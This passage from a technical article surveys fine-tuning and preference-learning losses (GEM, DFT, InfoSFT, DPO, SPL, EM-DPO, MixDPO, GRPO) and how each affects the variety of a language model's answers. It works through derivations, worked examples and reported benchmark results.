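where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 1 by default. Suppose training raises B to 90%. The penalty is zero if A has 9.4% and C has 0.6%, because their ratio is unchanged. If C has fallen to 0.01% and A has the rest, the penalty is 0.18. But the penalty is also zero when B has 99.9% and A and C share the last 0.1% in the original ratio. LP-SFT protects the alternatives from each other and leaves the recorded token free to take everything. It also protects an invalid answer such as D if the base model gives it a high enough probability.

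Wang, Bi and colleagues did not want the penalty to limit the recorded token's probability. If that token stays in the set, or if the probabilities are not rescaled, the penalty works against the ordinary loss. With three equally likely tokens, the recorded token's probability then stops rising at 0.60 to 0.67 instead of reaching 1.

Their ablation used Qwen3 4B and averaged nine scores for maths, coding and general knowledge. Some were pass@k scores, which measure the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

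| Version | Average of nine scores | MATH-500, pass@16 | HumanEval+, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.3 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Full LP-SFT | 58.8 | 83.4 | 92.3 |
| Recorded token kept in the set | 57.2 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| No rescaling | 56.8 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Neither step | 57.5 | 84.0 | 89.6 |

Of the four variants, the full method had the best average but the lowest maths pass@k. Its higher average came from coding and from single-sample accuracy on MATH-500. The differences are small, but they give little support for letting the recorded token reach probability 1 when the aim is varied responses.

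The researchers also measured how many alternatives disappeared. Among tokens to which the base model gave at least 5% probability, the share that fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning was 3.7% to 13.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, about 70% for DFT and 0.8% to 1.8% for LP-SFT. This is good evidence that the penalty preserves alternative tokens, but those tokens may not lead to different answers. For example, "Divide", "let" and "we" probably begin the same step of the solution. Where the base model was split among about ten tokens, most of them were digits in things like dates and web addresses, and all but one of those digits may be wrong.

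LP-SFT takes little extra compute. For a model with 72 billion parameters, storing the base probabilities took 25 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning took 120 hours with or without the penalty.

### Keeping the model less certain

Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), which Ziniu Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the method that most later work uses for comparison. It adds a term to the ordinary loss that discourages the model from concentrating on its own most probable tokens:

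$$-\log p(y)+\sum_v s(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $s$ is a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, computed at a temperature $\beta$ below 1, and training treats it as a constant. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this loss has the same gradient as $-\beta\log s(y)$ with $s$ allowed to vary. So GEM fits the sharpened copy to the data, and the model's own distribution stays softer than that copy. With $\beta=0.7$ and two options, the model gives the recorded token 96% probability when the sharpened copy gives it 99%.

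A simpler alternative is to train a model to the minimum of the ordinary loss and then sample at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which would give the same distribution. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the two methods differ in practice because fine-tuning stops before either model reaches the minimum of its loss.

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) object in *SED-SFT* that GEM encourages variety everywhere, including at tokens where only one choice makes sense. Their method adds $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ to the loss, where $p$ is the recorded token's probability, but only at positions where the model's two most likely tokens have a low combined probability. In their best setting, the term applies at about 30% of positions.

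Chen and colleagues describe the term as pushing $p$ toward 0.5, but with their weight of 1 it is too weak to hold $p$ there. The slope of the combined loss is $-1/p+2p-1$, which is negative for every $p$ below 1, so the minimum is still at $p=1$. The term changes how fast $p$ approaches 1. At $p=0.9$ the push toward the recorded token is 72% weaker than without the term, and at $p=0.2$ it is 12% stronger. The term does not affect which alternatives get the remaining probability.

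On competition maths problems, SED-SFT's outputs shared fewer word sequences with one another than those of the other methods. Its Self-BLEU score (lower means more varied text) was 35.6, compared with 38.5 for GEM, 43.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and 51.3 for DFT. Its average accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. An accuracy benefit appeared only after a further stage of reinforcement learning, where Llama 3.2 3B reached 37.7% instead of 35.7%. That gain depends on how positions are selected. Applying the term to 50% of them instead of 30% reduced accuracy to 35.7%, and applying it to 80% reduced it to 34.2%.

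Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, Tempered Focal (TOFU), combines GEM with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. They attribute lost variety to two causes: forgetting what the model learned in pretraining, which GEM is meant to limit, and neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, which focal loss is meant to correct. TOFU multiplies GEM's gradient by

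$$g(p)=(1-p)^\gamma-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

where $\gamma$ is now an adjustable power. With $\gamma=2$, the multiplier is 1.22 when the recorded token has probability 0.1 and 0.03 when it has 0.9. If most recorded answers to similar prompts suggest a hike, the few that suggest cooking therefore get more influence. So do the few that contain mistakes.

This is the only one of these studies that tested open-ended writing. The researchers fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and had another model rate the quality of the outputs from 0 to 5. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

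| Loss | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short prompts: Self-BLEU | Short prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR, an earlier diversity loss | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU kept most of the quality gained from fine-tuning and lost much less variety. λ-PR's outputs were the most varied in the table but the lowest in quality. Self-BLEU compares only wording, but TOFU also came first on NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier to count responses that differ in meaning.

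On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, TOFU raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the share of individual answers that were correct from 60.1% to 46.8%. This may be acceptable to someone who samples many answers and can check them, but probably not to a user who sees only one.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning and its effect on spread

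Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which Yongliang Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, treated as a constant when computing the gradient. A recorded token that the model gives a 1% probability therefore gets a hundredth of the usual update. This is meant to stop unlikely tokens from causing large, damaging changes to the model, and it often improves single-sample accuracy in maths.

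Multiplying the gradient of $\log p$ by $p$ gives the gradient of $p$. DFT therefore maximises the average probability of the recorded token, while ordinary fine-tuning maximises its average log probability. If the population's answers are split 50/30/20, a model that matches the split has an average probability of 0.38, the target's collision probability. A model that always suggests a hike, the most common answer, averages 0.5, so mode collapse minimises this loss even with unlimited data from the right population.

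*InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) found that the entropy of a DFT model's outputs fell to nearly zero during training on maths, while ordinary fine-tuning kept it high. DFT had a lower pass@8 than ordinary fine-tuning in five of six maths comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, DFT scored 29.6% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 57.4%.

Their analysis also gives a clear account of what a single recorded answer should do. If the population gives the answer with probability $p^*$ and the model gives it with probability $p$, the ideal update raises or lowers $p$ to $p^*$. So if 20% of people would cook for friends, one recorded suggestion to cook should move the model to 20% and no further. But a developer with one answer per prompt doesn't know $p^*$. InfoSFT replaces it with a constant, 0.93, and gives each token the weight

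$$p\,\big[\mathrm{logit}(0.93)-\mathrm{logit}(p)\big]_+$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The weight is 0.28 for a token at 5%, 1.29 at 50%, 0.35 at 90% and zero from 93% upward. Sabbaghi and colleagues based the constant on the average confidence of models in their own tokens, most of which have only one sensible value. At the token that decides between a hike and a museum, 0.93 is far too high.

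InfoSFT had a higher pass@8 than ordinary fine-tuning and DFT in all six maths comparisons. But it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the data had an unfamiliar format with long written reasoning, because it gave little weight to the unlikely tokens that the model needed to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning for one epoch followed by InfoSFT for the next gave the best results on one of the two test sets.

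Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, attribute DFT's narrowing to a feedback loop in which a token with a high probability gets a large weight, which raises its probability and then its weight. They sorted recorded tokens into five groups by their probability before training. During DFT, the typical token's probability rose toward one in the groups that started highest and fell toward zero in those that started lowest.

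To fix this, PriFT takes the weights from the model as it was before fine-tuning and never updates them. With the same weighting formula otherwise, average pass@16 on five maths benchmarks changed as follows:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| DFT | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Same weights from the frozen model | 68.6 | 63.8 |

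DFT had a mixed effect on pass@16 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the weights helped both models, but the frozen model has to be the original one. Fine-tuning it first on as few as 2,000 examples made its weights much less useful.

### What the losses would do with pooled answers

When the model memorises a single pair, most of these losses raise the probability of the recorded answer to 1, but InfoSFT stops at 0.93. The losses differ more when the model pools many similar prompts, each with one recorded answer. Suppose those answers follow the 50/30/20 split, the model starts at 80/15/5, and each answer is one token. Training until the probabilities settle gives approximately these results.

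| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| SED-SFT, at a selected position | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| GEM, $\beta=0.7$ | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| LP-SFT | 57% | 29% | 13% |
| InfoSFT | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| PriFT, frozen probabilities as weights | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| DFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Of these losses, only the ordinary one reproduces the population's distribution of answers. SED-SFT and GEM flatten that distribution, which makes rare mistakes more likely, as well as rare good answers. Under GEM, an error in one in a thousand recorded answers would appear in about six in a thousand outputs. LP-SFT and PriFT pull the result toward the base model. PriFT strengthens the model's preference for hikes because it multiplies the training weight by the model's initial probability. Propensity weighting of the model's own samples would correct that preference because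 it divides by the same probability.

The ordinary loss does better in these calculations, but they assume plenty of data and a model that doesn't memorise it. When those conditions fail, a loss that is wrong in theory can still bring an overconfident model closer to the target. For example, GEM flattens the model's distribution, which may offset some of the overconfidence caused by training for several epochs on a small dataset.

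### Adding sampled responses to a demonstration

A developer can also sample further responses to the same prompt and score them. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, build a group of eight responses for each maths problem: the recorded solution, three from a larger model and four from the model in training. Each response gets a reward $R$, and its advantage is

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

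Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers it for the others. If five of the eight solutions are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct one has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.29. Two different correct methods get the same advantage, which a developer who wants variety needs. Another rule limits the updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

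Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scored 70.5% on the MATH benchmark with Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), 64.4% with DFT and 60.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the group comparison lowered GFT's score to 63.9%, and removing the limit on updates lowered it to 66.0%.

Gan and colleagues also report that GFT gives more varied solutions, but their evidence is doubtful. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, so it cannot fall as k grows. Yet their average score for GFT falls from 62.2% at Pass@128 to 61.9% at Pass@256. On one benchmark the two scores are 85.3% and 85.2%, and GFT's ordinary accuracy is also 85.2%. These figures look like average accuracies, which don't measure variety.

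The method carries over poorly to the weekend prompt. If all eight suggestions are valid and get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a scorer gives four hikes 8 points each, two museum visits 7 and two evenings of cooking 5, the advantages are 0.82, 0 and −1.63, so training moves probability from cooking to hiking. Scores of 8.0, 7.9 and 7.7 would give the same advantages, because the method divides by the standard deviation. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks with subjective rewards need further work.

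When there is no answer key, a developer can infer the reward from the demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. One version trains a classifier to distinguish recorded responses from the model's own samples and rewards samples that look like recorded ones. This classifier works like the one that estimates propensity weights, so the reward favours answers that people give more often than the model does. The method also requires pooling across prompts, because a classifier that can memorise which answer belongs to which prompt will reward only the recorded answer, making the target one-hot again.

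### From maths and code to open-ended prompts

Apart from Klypa and Cherednichenko's writing tests, the evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from maths, coding and factual questions. Researchers choose these tasks because a program can check the answers, and they usually measure variety with pass@k. But pass@k measures whether a model can reach a correct answer, not how many methods it can use. A model that knows one method for each problem and carries it out correctly a quarter of the time has a pass@16 of 99%, the same as a model that knows ten methods and is right equally often.

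The maths results do support the narrower claim that weights based on the model's current confidence can remove useful alternatives, while weights or ratios from the original model can preserve them. The same should happen when the alternatives are different suggestions for a weekend, since the losses act on tokens in the same way. It is uncertain how much this would help there, because a loss that preserves alternatives also preserves bad ones, which a checker discards in maths but an ordinary user has no checker to remove.

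None of these studies compares a model's answers with how often people give each answer, and they provide even less evidence about differing preferences. A recorded response doesn't show who else would have liked it, and the alternatives borrowed from the base model reflect its training text. If that text rarely contains the views of some group, models fine-tuned with LP-SFT or PriFT will rarely express them either.

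A developer who has only one response per prompt can still test whether a special loss is worth using by asking 20 people to answer each of 50 prompts. The resulting 1,000 answers are too few to train on but enough to estimate roughly how often people give each common answer. A useful baseline is ordinary fine-tuning for one epoch, sampled at a few temperatures, because it may achieve much of what GEM does without changing the training code.

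## Learning from comparisons when annotators disagree

After fine-tuning on recorded responses, most chat models are trained further on comparisons. Annotators compare two or more responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce the kind they chose. Unlike a single recorded answer, a comparison can show that a response is bad, as when an annotator rejects D (last Tuesday's lecture) as an answer to the weekend prompt. Comparisons are also often easier to make and more reliable than numerical ratings, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). But when annotators like several answers, or disagree about which is best, this training can remove most of the variety in a model's responses.

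### From choices to scores

The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ a single score $r(y)$, called its reward, and the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

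If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that annotators will split 50/50 between them. If the first response scores 0.1 higher, the model predicts that 52.5% will choose it, and if it scores 3 higher, 95%. To train a reward model, a developer minimises $-\log\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$ over pairs in which an annotator chose $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$. This is logistic regression on score differences, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss.

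The score reflects whatever influenced the annotators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of an annotator who chooses a longer response because it looks more helpful, and one who rewards confidence in a wrong answer.

### What one score leaves out

Suppose half of the annotators rank three weekend suggestions A (hike), B (museum), C (cook for friends), and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, as it would if nobody cared which suggestion they got. Any of the three would do in that case, but with two opposed groups, a hike is the best answer for half of the people and the worst for the rest, while the museum is everyone's second choice. Adding annotators doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because the percentages stay the same.

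Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for a fit, which requires the log odds around every cycle of comparisons to add up to zero. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Then two-thirds choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C, and two-thirds choose C over A. Each comparison has log odds of 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08 rather than zero. Training still produces scores, but they are all equal and wrongly predict a 50/50 split for every pair. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that cycles can also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

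### How training enlarges a small preference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the language model $p$ to earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_p\ \sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is reverse KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Three steps give the best possible $p$.

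1. Write out the divergence and collect the terms. The objective becomes $-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\dfrac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$.
2. The denominators don't add up to 1, so divide them by their sum $Z$ to get a probability distribution, $p^*(y)=p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$.
3. The objective is now $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. Training can't change $Z$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $p=p^*$.

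The optimum is therefore

$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. The last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

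$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model already gives A, B and C the target probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's and C's. Only 52.5% of annotators would choose A over B. With $\beta=0.05$, the formula multiplies A's probability by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, before rescaling.

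| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.003% | 0.002% |

Developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one of two responses and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the optimal model produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Training may stop well before this optimum, but it moves the model toward it.

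### Repeated names in generated stories

Fully trained models can produce a narrow range of stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

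They searched Olmo 3's public training data to find the source. The words were rare in the web text used for pretraining but more common in the stories used afterwards, especially in the later stages.

| Stage | Stories | Share containing any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

A mild preference among annotators could raise shares like these until nearly all stories use the same words. If a fine-tuned model used the words in 3% of its stories and $\beta$ were 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.27 would raise that share to 87% in the optimal policy. That advantage means 57% of annotators would choose a story with the words over one without them.

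Whether this happened is uncertain. Hamilton and Mimno counted words in the accepted stories of the preference pairs but not in the rejected ones. DPO learns from the difference between accepted and rejected responses, so if the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't directly train the model to favour lighthouses. Most of the stories containing these words (2,092) were also in the supervised data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but they leave the question to future work. Their tracing covers only one model's data.

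The models can still produce other names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that banning the common names mostly led models to repeat new ones. Their alternative has the model write a story with placeholders and propose five sets of names, and a program favours the sets whose names have appeared least often. With this method, the average chance that two characters from a model's stories share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The method controls only names, so the stories could still repeat other features, such as their setting.

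### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. Removing the penalty would make matters worse, since the best model would then always give the highest-scoring answer. The difficulty is that the penalty does two jobs with one coefficient:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=-H(p)+H(p,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the model's answers are. The cross-entropy $H(p,p_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_y p(y)\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is large when the model gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. A small $\beta$ lets the model learn from the rewards, but it also weakens the protection for variety. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each part its own coefficient:

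$$\max_p\ \sum_y p(y)\,r(y)+\alpha H(p)-\beta H(p,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimum is now $p(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, and setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF or DPO.

Suppose the reference model gives the 50/30/20 split, and annotators from the same population compare the answers. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, 62.5% choose A over B, and the rewards are the logarithms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum depends on $\alpha$ as follows.

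| $\alpha$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 0.2 | 93.7% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 51.7% | 29.5% | 18.9% |

Ordinary DPO trains a model that already matched the population to suggest a hike almost every time. With $\alpha=1$, the model stays close to the population, but the reference model has very little influence. If the reference model gives one response a millionth of the probability of another and the two have equal rewards, the trained model gives the first a quarter of the probability of the second. The reward model therefore has to give nonsense low rewards, because the reference model does little to suppress it.

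In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values of $\alpha$ between these extremes. They suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in which annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons. Much of that disagreement may be random, and a model that reproduces every disagreement in proportion also reproduces careless choices.

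One experiment compared SPL with DPO at higher sampling temperatures, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Three measures of variety were paired with three measures of quality. SPL gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than ordinary temperature scaling in all nine pairs, and a better one than every other sampling method in six. At a temperature of 1.4, DPO's stories began to contain non-words. SPL avoids most of this because it flattens the distribution over whole responses, whereas temperature flattens it at every token.

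The extra variety also helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest problems from GSM8K, SPL with 128 samples beat standard DPO by 10% and temperature-scaled DPO by 4%, and it needed 84 samples to match standard DPO's result with 128. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, SPL's probabilities also better predicted whether its answers were right. None of these three tests measures whether a model gives each answer as often as people prefer it, which $\alpha=1$ should make it do.

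SPL still starts from one score per response. If two groups have opposite preferences, it can give each group's preferred response equal probability, but the developer can't learn from it that the groups exist.

### Reward functions that vote like annotators

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single score with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that rank $y_1$ above $y_2$ equals the share of annotators who chose $y_1$. The method needs several votes on each pair but no information about who cast them.

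A developer can train a separate language model on each reward function and pick a model at random for each request, with probability equal to its function's weight. If functions with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 rank responses A, B and C highest, respectively, the outputs follow the 50/30/20 split even if each model always gives its function's top response.

A small set of reward functions can be enough to approximate the share of annotators who prefer each response. Suppose a developer could draw $k$ annotators at random and use their true preferences as the reward functions. If a share $s$ of the population prefers $y_1$ in a given pair, the share in the sample has variance $s(1-s)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01. However, nobody observes annotators' full preferences, and the researchers prove that finding a perfectly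 calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

In their approximate method, the first reward model learns the share of annotators who chose each response, each later model learns the remaining errors, and a program readjusts all the weights after each addition. They tried this with Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower squared error on new prompts than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six.

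That comparison is easier to win than it sounds, because the single function has to predict that all annotators agree. If 63% of them choose one response, the single function's squared error is at least 0.137, while a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.017. Two reward functions that always contradict each other would predict 50% for every pair without having learned anything about people. By this arithmetic, they would beat the best single function on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%, which includes MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%) but not PersonalLLM (76%) or a set of Reddit summaries (84%). An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that outputs probabilities would have been a more demanding baseline.

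Matching how people split on every pair also doesn't determine how often each answer is someone's favourite. If half of people rank hikes first, museums second and cooking third, and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits 50/50. The same happens if half rank museums first, hikes second and cooking third, and the other half reverse that order. A model built on the first set of rankings suggests hikes and cooking, while a model built on the second suggests museums and cooking. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that overcoming it would require people to rank or choose from more than two answers at a time.

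### Hidden types of annotator

Recording which annotator made each choice can help a developer find groups of annotators with different preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that every annotator belongs to one of a fixed number of types, that the type stays the same across prompts, and that it doesn't affect which prompts the annotator sees. Their method, EM-DPO, doesn't require anyone to label the types. It combines DPO with expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for finding hidden groups.

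1. Make one copy of the language model for each type.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type from how well each copy predicts that person's choices.
3. Train each copy with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that copy's type.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and an annotator makes three choices. The first type's copy of the model gives each choice a probability of 0.8, and the second type's copy gives each 0.4. The products are 0.512 and 0.064, so the probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.064), or about 89%.

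If each annotator compares only one pair of responses, it can be impossible to learn how their preferences differ, however many annotators there are. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with two equally large groups whose preferences are exact opposites. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if all the annotators were indifferent. Asking annotators to choose among three responses can distinguish these cases. Suppose half of them rank three weekend suggestions in the order hike, museum, cooking, and the other half rank them in reverse. Then half choose the hike, half choose cooking and nobody chooses the museum, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time.

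Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 result from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given unlimited people and varied responses. Their result also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. Many varied two-way comparisons from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features. Annotators for Community Alignment choose among four responses, so the dataset retains information that separate pairs would lose.

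A simulation tested the theory on people with three personality types. The first two types were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of the population. Each person made one choice. The table shows how often the best-matching model in each set correctly predicted a type's preferences. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
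| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the opposed types but slightly hurt the third type, and the results remained far below those obtained when the types were known. In a second simulation, based on survey answers from four countries, each person answered 32 questions. EM-DPO predicted British and Pakistani preferences better than a single DPO model did, but Indonesian and Mexican preferences slightly worse.

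To combine the copies into one model, Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret of any type, where regret is the reward a type loses by not having its own model. The largest regret fell from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 in the survey simulation, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality simulation. This goal differs from matching a population. With the two opposed groups, it could favour the museum that neither group ranks first, and it protects a small type as much as a large one.

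### Different strengths of preference

People who agree on which response is better may still differ in how much better they think it is. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let the $\beta$ in DPO's loss vary, because there it also sets how sharply people distinguish between two responses. Their loss averages over a distribution of $\beta$ that the program learns during training:

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

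Imai and colleagues tried two distribution families for $\beta$, log-normal and gamma, which added about 2% and 10% to the training time. In both, $\beta$ is always positive, so the method assumes that everyone agrees on the direction of a preference. If $\Delta$ is above zero, every value of $\beta$ predicts that more than half of people choose $y^+$. The method still can't distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from indifference, and they acknowledge that it leaves out disagreement over what counts as quality.

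The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's response better than that of the same model before preference training.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
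| Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version of MixDPO was at least as good as DPO every time, but only its gain with Pythia on PRISM was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gains but did significantly worse than DPO with both models on Anthropic HH, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that MixDPO doesn't reduce overall performance.

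Imai and colleagues also report that on PRISM, MixDPO raised the average preference margin across demographic groups. The margin is the log probability of the response a person chose minus that of the response they rejected. Its average is a poor measure of whether a model preserves disagreement. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, the log probability of A exceeds that of B by 0.41 in a model that matches them, but the average margin keeps rising past that point as the model moves all its probability to A.

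## Reinforcement learning that keeps several good answers

A developer who can grade responses automatically doesn't need recorded answers or human comparisons. The model writes its own responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The standard form of this training tends to leave one dominant answer, even when the grader scores others equally. Several recent methods change the reward to prevent that.

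### Sampling and scoring a group

Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each update has four steps.

1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt from the current model, often 8 or 16.
2. Give each response a reward, such as 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.
3. Convert the rewards into advantages, as Group Fine-Tuning does, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation.
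4. Raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower the probability of the others, with a limit on how far one update can go.

As with Group Fine-Tuning, a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update.

### Why common answers gain more

Treat each answer $i$ as a single choice with score $z_i$ and softmax probability $p_i$. With reward $r_i$, the expected reward is

$$J=\sum_k p_k r_k$$

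Raising $z_i$ increases $p_i$ at rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_k$ at rate $p_kp_i$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i r_i-p_i\sum_k p_k r_k=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The factor $p_i$ is there because the model learns only from what it samples, and it samples common answers more often.

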